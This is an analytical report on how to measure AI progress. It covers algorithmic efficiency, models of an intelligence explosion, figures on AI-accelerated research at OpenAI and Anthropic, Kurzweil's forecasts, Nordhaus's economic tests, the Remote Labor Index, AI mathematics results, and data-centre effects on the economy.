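For this reason, the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability can fall much faster than the compute needed to reach a new one. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the compute needed to match an existing level, including post-training, fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objected that a few inefficient models, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, produced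 most of this result. Their developers had used a great deal of computing power to make up for weaker methods, so almost any successor would look much more efficient.

Comparing individual models can give a badly wrong rate of progress, because the difference between them may reflect a gap between companies rather than improvement over time. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and trained it with about a fifth of the computing power for similar performance. Epoch AI notes that a fivefold gain in one month, repeated for a year, would be 5¹², or more than 240 million times.

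### Whether methods now dominate

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things:

| Source | Period | Efficiency gain a year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 team | 2012–2023 | About 3 times | Pretraining |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | About 2.1 times | Pretraining, rebuilt from experiments |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | About 1.9 times | Pretraining of small models with public methods |
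| Ho and colleagues | To 2025 | About 6 times | Leading models, mostly pretraining |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | Catching up with an existing level |
| Epoch AI | 2026 estimate | About 10 times | All training, including post-training |

Epoch AI's figure of tenfold a year is one researcher's best guess, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. He doubts that better algorithms alone account for it. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times more efficient, although the two designs aren't very different. He thinks both better data and methods whose benefits grow with scale help to explain such figures, but he isn't sure they are enough.

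In December 2026 Kaplan said that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, made a similar point that day, writing that better training methods let a model reach a higher level with the same computing power or less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress, with the rest coming from more training compute and more spending on data.

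Anthropic's training figures support Kaplan's claim. Most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, a total that xAI had already passed with Grok 3 in February 2025. Extra training compute therefore can't explain why those models are better than Grok 3. Epoch AI also observes that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. But neither fact shows what percentage of the gains came from better methods, and Anthropic has not published the tests of new methods at old scales that would let outsiders calculate it.

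Even an accurate percentage would understate the role of computing power, since developers also need it for the experiments that find better methods. Methods that help only at scale take especially large amounts of computing power to find, because a small test may show no benefit. With the same researchers but a tenth of the chips, Anthropic would probably have found fewer of these methods, and that loss would appear in the split as slower progress in methods.

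## Checking whether AI research is speeding itself up

Companies now use AI to find methods that make the next AI better. If this loop kept getting stronger, progress could accelerate without more chips or researchers. People predicted such a loop, on grounds of either intelligence or speed, decades before any machine could help with AI research.

### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow.

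He did not work out how much better each machine would be. Suppose the first one designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, the successor designs one that is 5 points better, and the gains keep halving. Every machine improves on the last, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink like this.

Yudkowsky made the argument from speed on a mailing list in November 1996, and Hanson (1996) quoted it in his reply. Computing power doubles every two years. Once computers do the research as well as people, it doubles every two subjective years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. Each doubling lets them think twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long:

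2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so computing power would become infinite four years after machines reached the human level.

Hanson answered that computing power does not equal smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a doubling every two subjective years. The first objection does not apply, because the argument starts with machines already as intelligent as human researchers. The second points to an unstated premise, that only thinking speed limits progress. Chip designers also wait for factories and tests, and the outside world would only seem slower to faster minds, as in Hutter's simulation.

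Suppose a doubling of computing power takes 18 months of thinking and 6 months of manufacturing and testing, and only the thinking speeds up. Successive doublings then take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, and the time never falls below six months. Computing power grows eightfold in just over four years. It would eventually grow almost fourfold a year, but it would never become infinite.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, agreed that the scenario was not plausible. He had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and he noted that it omitted any increase in intelligence beyond speed. Later, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or received sealed computers from 2018. He thought chip progress would come nowhere near falling back to its 1998 pace in the first case or becoming ten times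 faster in the second. Faster computers help chip designers, but much less than in proportion to their speed.

### Two kinds of improvement

Good also wrote that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people were more imaginative (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Making machines calculate even faster would not have made them imaginative.

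Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research using a similar distinction. He uses "capability" more narrowly than usual, to mean the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. "Efficiency" is the research output that AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. An agent's efficiency rises if it gets better at debugging or needs less computing power to do it, but its capability rises only when it can do a task that previously needed a person.

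The standard economic model of research adds up all research effort in one unit, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. A thousand students who can't tell which experiment is worth running would probably run a thousand poor ones, though he offers no measurement of this. In his own model, quantity can still replace quality within a single task.

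The model has one equation for progress:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of AI technology, R is research output, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate more of each other's work. The exponent β is positive because ideas get harder to find. Once developers have removed duplicated web pages from their training data, for example, they can't make the same gain again.

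Better technology then feeds back into research. Efficiency grows in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). A software intelligence explosion, which is a self-sustaining acceleration with computing power and human labour held fixed, requires both of these conditions:

efficiency: λ × η > β

capability: λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

The number σ measures how easily extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others. When σ is zero, extra work can't make up for the shortfall at all. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61.

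Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1. When the technology level doubles, harder ideas halve the growth rate. Research output must quadruple to offset this, because so much effort is duplicated that four times the research only doubles progress. Efficiency must therefore more than quadruple with each doubling of technology, or the fixed stock of chips will supply too little AI labour. The share of tasks that only people can do must also fall by more than 42%, or those tasks will slow the research.

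Improvements in efficiency and capability can't replace each other. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the project still can't be completed until people finish theirs. If only capability improves, the same chips are split among more tasks, so each gets less AI labour.

### The ceiling on research output

Human tasks set a ceiling on research capacity even when computing power is unlimited:

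ceiling = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

L is the capacity of the human researchers working alone, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. With σ at 0.61, the exponent is about −2.56. If AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.56), or about 5.9 times what people could do alone. If AI can do 90%, the ceiling is 0.1^(−2.56), or about 366 times.

Real companies have a limited number of chips. The table applies Tadepalli's full formula to different amounts of AI labour, measured by how many human researchers it would replace on the tasks AI can do.

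| AI labour compared with human labour | Capacity if AI can do half the tasks | Capacity if AI can do 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.2 times | 4 times |
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 11 times |
| 100 times | 5.5 times | 68 times |
| Unlimited | 5.9 times | 366 times |

Raising the automated share from half to 90% adds little to research capacity when there is three times as much AI labour as human labour, but multiplies it by more than twelve when there is a hundred times as much.

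The ceiling is very sensitive to σ, and Tadepalli notes that nobody has estimated σ for AI research. He borrows 0.61 from a model of the whole economy. The two ceilings would be 2 and 10 times human capacity if σ were zero, and 59 and about 760,000 times if it were 0.83, the top of his range.

### Whether the conditions hold

To compare the model with data, Tadepalli turns each condition into a rate of return that must exceed 1. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, and the capability return is the number of times the ceiling doubles.

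He estimates that AI efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and staff at the leading laboratories by 2.4. Dividing the logarithms gives 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling.

The capability return is harder to estimate because no company has published a full list of research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. He assumes a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people have to do half the work, one doubling leaves them with 20% of the total and the next leaves 8%. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better methods and the rest to growing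 training compute.

| Return | Estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations, each with different values for six uncertain inputs. Capability alone passed in 37% of them and efficiency alone in 7%. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of one, since the share depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

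The simulation results depend most on how fast efficiency grows. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Tadepalli combined four estimates of this growth, which range from almost none to a factor of 3.2 a year. The highest estimate alone would give a return of 1.36, and the lowest about 0.1. The sixfold yearly gain estimated for leading models would give 2.1, but it mostly describes the cost of training, while his model needs the cost of running an AI model at a fixed level of performance.

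The model's most serious omission is probably the computing power that researchers need for experiments. A thousand extra AI researchers would have to share the same chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli calls this one of the biggest potential bottlenecks but accounts for it only indirectly, by letting research inputs grow faster in some simulations. Counting computing power for experiments as an input alongside staff lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80, which is too low for an explosion.

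The capability condition has a wider margin. With the other inputs unchanged, the return would still be about 1 if the time horizon doubled every 15 months instead of every 131 days. But the estimate of how much work each doubling automates comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. If Tadepalli had included tasks longer than one hour, the return would have fallen to about 1.4.

The model leaves out some factors that could make an explosion more likely. In the model, people always keep some tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research. If AI became far better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would represent this only as higher efficiency on that task.

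### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

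Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. This conflicts with Tadepalli's assumption that whether AI can do a task depends only on the task's length. We also can't tell from an average success rate whether the remaining failures are in work that delays everything else.

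OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of assigned tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though the agents haven't improved. Researchers might instead assign harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, in which case 46% would understate the improvement. OpenAI could settle this by giving the March and October agents the same tasks.

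Other figures describe how much researchers use AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this does not mean they produced 3.1 times as much research. An agent may spend eight hours on something a person would finish in one, or the reverse, so the 3.1 can't be used directly in Tadepalli's formula. By October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, but part of that rise may come from a switch to more expensive models.

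Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August. Agents probably helped, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, as in Tadepalli's model. It also thinks computing power may limit research more as other bottlenecks ease.

People still make many of the decisions. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before September needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. In November OpenAI wrote that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

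A small experiment on whole research projects found a similar limit. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers wrote down the main questions from their two unpublished AI papers, and agents received thousands of dollars' worth of AI use to investigate them. The agents proposed directions close to the original ones and solved the engineering problems, but could not judge when they had answered a question adequately. The researchers graded the results below the standard of a leading conference. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but the experiment did test whether agents can judge their own results, which tests with automatic scoring leave out.

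Agents' performance inside companies also casts doubt on the time horizons in Tadepalli's estimate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with lengths extrapolated from benchmarks. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark extrapolation. Tadepalli's result depends only on growth, so a constant gap would not affect it, but slower growth would lower the capability return.

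### How much faster Anthropic is improving

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined what this implies for research. If researchers spent half their time on code, and every project needed a fixed mix of code and other work, even instant coding could at most double the number of projects and the amount of code. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that extra code can partly replace other work. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output.

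This assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. A commenter on Kwa's note described a team that tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often. Such a team would merge far more code but make little extra progress.

Surveys of researchers are another weak source of evidence. The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best coding agents. If output rises in proportion to staff, one person with agents produces as much as about 1.7 people without them. But the question was hypothetical, and people judge their own speed badly. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence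 about risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions.

A better measure is how fast the models improve. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed its researchers and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

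Much of this depends on Anthropic's capability index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Possible reasons for the difference are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

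METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of that increase. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this guess. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that an earlier jump in benchmark scores could have been due to chance, or to an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not keep repeating.

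Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document added that it was plausible the company had exceeded that factor, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

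In an explosion, progress would keep accelerating even with the same chips and staff. A confirmed doubling in speed would not be enough, because a useful tool could double the speed once without raising it further. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, so its recent record isn't a direct test of whether progress would keep accelerating with fixed resources.

### Figures that would show acceleration

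The table lists what a rise in each reported figure would show, and what else could produce it.

| Figure | What a rise shows | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI per researcher | More use of AI | More expensive models |
| Agent hours per human workday | More use of AI | Slower or less efficient agents |
| Code merged per day | More activity | Longer or less useful code |
| Experiments per researcher | More activity | More chips |
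| Share of assigned tasks that agents finish alone | AI can do more of the work | Easier assignments |
| Yearly gain on a capability index | Faster progress | More chips, more staff or tuning to benchmarks |
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed level | Faster growth in efficiency | More staff or more chips for experiments |

Only the last two rows measure the pace of progress, and an assessor has to compare them with the growth of chips and staff. If a company made its models three times as efficient in one year, 4.5 times in the next and eight times in the year after, with the same number of chips and people, that would be strong evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. If its number of chips quadrupled every year, the same gains would be much weaker evidence.

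The most useful measure of capability would be the share of research work that AI can do. Anthropic has come closest to measuring this. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. It has published only the totals. If it also published the ratings for each task, outsiders could see which work still needs people and whether that work is shrinking.

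A company could also run a version of Yudkowsky's Intel experiment. For three months, it could give randomly chosen teams last year's agents, let the other teams keep the current ones, and give both groups the same computing power. It would then compare how much each group had reduced the cost of training or running models, not how much code they had written or how many experiments they had run. If the company repeated the trial every year and the advantage of newer agents kept growing, the feedback loop would be getting stronger. If the advantage stayed the same, each generation of agents would still be helping, but by no more than the last.

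## Checking whether the promised changes in science and the economy are happening

In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years, medical progress would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. American life expectancy rose by about two years over that decade. The prediction was wrong, but it was easy to check because it had a date, a threshold and a measure that governments already publish, and most promises about AI lack at least one of these.

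### Turning a promise into a test

Before looking at any results, an assessor should write down the promise and its date, a result to check that is recorded by someone other than whoever made the promise, the threshold for success, and whether the result depends mainly on computing power or on intelligence.

Kurzweil has stressed that dates matter. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports his view that technology businesses usually fail because their timing is wrong, not because they can't build what they planned.

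Without a threshold, people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a prediction came true. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2019 computers would be everywhere, so lacking one would rarely be a problem for students. Volunteers who later graded his predictions disagreed about this one more than any other, possibly because they understood "everywhere" and "rarely" differently.

The note about causes matters because a prediction can come true for the wrong reason. Kurzweil also expected most teaching and meetings to be remote by 2019. That was false in 2019, and it became true for a while in 2020 because of a pandemic rather than better technology.

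His date for the singularity has a related problem, because he bases it on an amount of hardware and not on the profound change he promises in what people can do. According to AI Impacts' summary of the argument, he chooses the 2040s because each year's new computers will then have a billion times the power of all human intelligence today.

| Promise | What an assessor still has to add | Depends mainly on |
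|---|---|---|
| By 2019, $4,000 (in 1999 dollars) buys 2 × 10^16 operations a second | The type of operation | Computing power |
| By 2011, life expectancy rises by more than a year every year | Which country, and at what age | Medical knowledge |
| By 2019, people routinely use translation machines in conversation | How often counts as "routinely" | Intelligence, and people's habits |
| AI leads to a world that cures all diseases | A date, and a measure of partial success | Intelligence, and the speed of medical trials |

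The last promise is Altman's, and it can't be proven false because it has no date. An assessor could replace it with a narrower one, such as that the cancer death rate at each age will halve between 2025 and 2035. If that did not happen, the broader promise would look very unlikely. If it did, the assessor would still have to find out how much of the fall came from AI and how much from earlier screening or less smoking.

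### How Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 turned out

The researcher Stuart Armstrong organised the most thorough grading of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions. He divided the predictions for 2019 into 105 statements and recruited volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Thirty-four people returned 3,078 ratings.

About half of the ratings were "false" and another 15% were "weakly false". "True" and "weakly true" each made up 12%. When the ratings for each prediction are averaged, only three of the 105 predictions come out as clearly true, and 32 come out as clearly false.

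Kurzweil's ten-year predictions had done better. *Assessing Kurzweil* describes an earlier grading of 172 predictions for 2009, in which nine volunteers rated 42% as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false. A second group's figures were 30% and 57%. Kurzweil himself counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct, or 86%. The two groups' scores differed by 12 points, and his was more than 40 points higher than either.

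Scores like these also depend on how the grader divides up the text. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. If the grader counts this as two predictions, the first is false and the second is true, so he scores 50% even though his only bold claim was wrong. The most accurate prediction for 2019 was that a human underclass would still be an issue. A fair score would give more credit for predictions that people at the time would have rejected.

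Armstrong's totals do not separate hardware from software, but nothing in the individual predictions suggests that hardware was easier to forecast. An expensive desktop computer in 2019 could perform about 10^13 operations a second, less than a thousandth of what Kurzweil had predicted for $4,000. Counting low-precision operations on graphics cards narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Carbon nanotubes did not replace silicon chips either. However, neural networks were widely used by 2019, and speech recognition and translation were good enough for everyday use. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* concluded that he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology and had done much better on software.

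This result is surprising for someone who thought computing power was the predictable part. It is also a judgement based on examples, and some of his software predictions failed badly, such as the one that simulated teachers would take over most education.

The worst predictions were about what people would commonly use. All the volunteers who rated them agreed that five predictions were false, and all five concerned virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images. Such a prediction comes true only if the hardware works, the software is good and millions of people prefer the new product to the old one, so it can fail in more ways than a prediction about chips.

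Kurzweil's defenders sometimes say that he was right but ten years early. Grading the same list again in 2029 would test this, but his score will probably rise even if he had no special insight, because many of the predictions describe inventions that will continue to exist once they are made. A fair test would compare his score with those of other forecasts from 1999, also graded in 2029.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

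In economics, a singularity is a point after which growth keeps accelerating because of computers and AI. The economist William Nordhaus looked for evidence of one in national accounts. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he argued that a singularity depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, especially labour.

The elasticity of substitution, σ in Tadepalli's model, measures how easily firms can replace labour with computing. Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour. If σ is 1.25, firms use about 14% more computing per worker, and their spending on computing rises by about 3% relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, they use only about 5% more, and that spending falls by about 5%. As computing gets cheaper, its share of the economy's income therefore grows if σ is above 1 and shrinks if σ is below 1. When σ is below 1, the work that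 computers can't do also limits growth, as it does in that model.

*Failed Singularity Model* describes one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which σ is 1.25, the number of workers is constant and technology makes capital 10% more productive every year. A simplified version shows why growth accelerates. Let s be the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and suppose the capital stock grows as fast as output. Then:

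growth rate = 10% × s / (1 − s)

The economy grows by about 4% a year when the capital share is 30%, by 10% when it is 50%, and by 90% when it is 90%. Although innovation never speeds up in this model, growth accelerates because the part of the economy that improves by 10% a year becomes a larger part of the whole.

The early stages are slow. If σ is 1.25 and effective capital per worker grows by 15% a year, the ratio of capital income to wages takes about 25 years to double. Wages in this model also rise faster and faster, at 80% of the growth rate of output. Workers' share of income shrinks even as their wages rise, so someone watching only for mass unemployment would miss this kind of singularity.

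Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with data. According to *Failed Singularity Model*, the best estimates contradicted four of them. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on an online forum, describes two of the tests. The model predicts that productivity growth will accelerate, but it was slowing. It also predicts that the share of income going to capital will approach 100%. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, which according to the summary means not before 2100.

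The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), came out almost two years before ChatGPT. Its data describe an economy that used software such as spreadsheets and web search, so they don't show how well a current model replaces a worker. The value of σ could be very different for a program that drafts emails than for an agent that finishes whole projects, so its past value may be a poor guide if AI is moving from drafting emails to finishing projects. The tests are still a useful standard because Nordhaus chose them before the present boom. An assessor who wants an earlier warning needs to look at particular kinds of work.

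### What the Remote Labor Index counts

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could complete paid freelance projects. Its 240 projects include product designs, animations, floor plans, video games and data analyses. Each comes with the client's instructions, any files the freelancer needed and the work a professional delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

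The agent gets the same instructions and files as the professional. Three people then compare the two results and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Evaluators rated 46% of all the agents' deliverables as poor quality and 36% as incomplete, with some rated as both. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

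Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results for three newer models with better software around them. The best of these, Claude Fable 5, scored 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

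The odds that a project passes grew at a nearly constant pace, by a little under 30% a month in the first period and about 30% in the second. In percentage points, the second jump looks much faster than the first, at 25 points in five months compared with 13 in eight, because percentages near zero move slowly, as earlier benchmarks showed.

The automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $10,000 building design equally. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects, but those were worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. An assessor interested in the economy should ask for the dollar figure too.

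The index also leaves out a lot of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring and other projects that involve talking with the client, jobs that require a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, but say the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could take over whole professions. A freelance designer, for example, has to find out what the client wants, which the index supplies in writing.

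Evaluators agreed with each other on 94.4% of verdicts in 2025, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because nearly all the work failed. If each evaluator had passed 3% of the work at random, they would still have agreed about 94% of the time. At a pass rate of 41%, random verdicts would agree only about half the time, so the same level of agreement would now be much stronger evidence. It may also be harder to achieve. Evaluators spent 11 minutes on an average project, and Mazeika and colleagues expect them to disagree more as the AI's work becomes more complex.

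A client does not know in advance which projects the AI will complete well. Suppose an attempt costs $10, checking it costs the client $40, and a failure means hiring a person for $200 after all. The expected cost of trying the AI first is:

$50 + (1 − success rate) × $200

Trying AI first costs the client $245 at a success rate of 2.5% and $218 at 15.8%, both more than the $200 it costs to hire a person. At 41.3% it costs $167, which saves the client $33. The break-even point is 25%. In this example, AI's success rate could rise sixfold without changing anyone's behaviour, and a further improvement could then lead many clients to switch to AI at once.

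Mazeika and colleagues also propose a measure of savings called "autoflation". It is the fall in the cost of the whole set of projects when a client uses the cheapest acceptable method for each. It leaves out failed attempts and the cost of checking, so it would show a saving even at an automation rate of 2.5%.

### Solving problems and understanding them

Mathematics is the clearest case of a promised change that has happened. Suppose an assessor in 2024 had set a test that required AI to find a proof settling one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions chosen in 2000, by the end of 2026. OpenAI passed it in September 2026, when it solved the Navier–Stokes problem by publishing a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution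 of prime numbers, followed in November.

The note about causes is harder to fill in. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, or roughly a century of running time for a single agent. That is a lot of computing power, but the origin of the method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the approach after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, humans did some of the essential thinking.

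Results on less famous problems give a better idea of how reliable the models are. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It solved or made progress on about 9% of them, which is impressive for research problems but means that it usually failed.

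Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to this way of measuring progress. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published in September, they accepted that AI can solve major problems but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A person who spends ten years on a famous problem usually produces new concepts that other mathematicians can use. A company that wants the answer as quickly as possible may get a correct proof that teaches people very little.

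The medallists' objection means that the number of solved problems is a poor measure of how much mathematics has gained, though the proofs are still just as impressive as evidence of ability. An assessor could choose twenty AI proofs from 2026 and twenty human proofs of similar importance, then check in 2029 how many later papers use ideas from each set to prove other results. If mathematicians cite the AI proofs only for their results and not for their methods, the medallists' concern was justified.

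In the laboratory sciences, an answer on paper still has to be tested. In September 2026, *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, reported on a survey of 637 American and British scientists. They estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. The study concludes that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

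Suppose a project takes ten weeks of reading and planning and thirty weeks of experiments. If AI cuts the first stage to one week, the project takes 31 weeks instead of 40. The scientist plans ten times as fast but finishes only 29% more projects a year, and untested ideas pile up. The figure of seven hours saved is also the scientists' own estimate, and METR's trial with programmers showed that people judge such savings badly.

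A test of Altman's promise about disease should therefore count treatments that pass large clinical trials rather than hypotheses, but those treatments arrive years after the idea. If AI began to suggest far better drugs in 2026 and trials took eight years, the approvals would come around 2034. Until then, an assessor could check whether drugs that AI helped to design pass early testing more often than other drugs.

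### Data centres, productivity and jobs

AI has already affected the American economy, mostly through construction. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small because most of the money goes on imports. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $7 billion of that buys foreign chips, GDP rises by only the other $3 billion. Furman puts the total gain at about 0.6% when he includes the extra spending by people made richer by rising share prices.

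GDP counts the concrete, wiring and wages that go into building a data centre, so one that never ran a model would add just as much during construction. Share prices reflect what investors expect AI to do later. Both effects would look the same if the models turned out to be useless, so they aren't evidence of intelligence at work and belong under computing power in the assessor's notes.

The construction boom could make one of Nordhaus's tests misleading. The profits of companies that sell chips and rent out data centres count as income from capital, so the boom could raise capital's share of income without AI replacing any workers.

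Evidence of useful intelligence would have to appear in productivity, the amount that people produce per hour of work. Furman calls the signs of gains from AI so far "debatable and not large". Moderate gains would be hard to see. If AI saves a fifth of all workers a tenth of their time, and they use that time to produce more, productivity rises by 2%. Spread over four years, that is half a percentage point a year, well within the normal variation in productivity growth.

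The jobs figures are also unclear. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* gives an unemployment rate of 4.0%, which is low by historical standards, although hiring has stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman Sachs also estimates that there are 319,000 more construction jobs linked to data centres than the earlier trend would have produced. Building data centres therefore seems to have created more jobs so far than companies say AI has eliminated.

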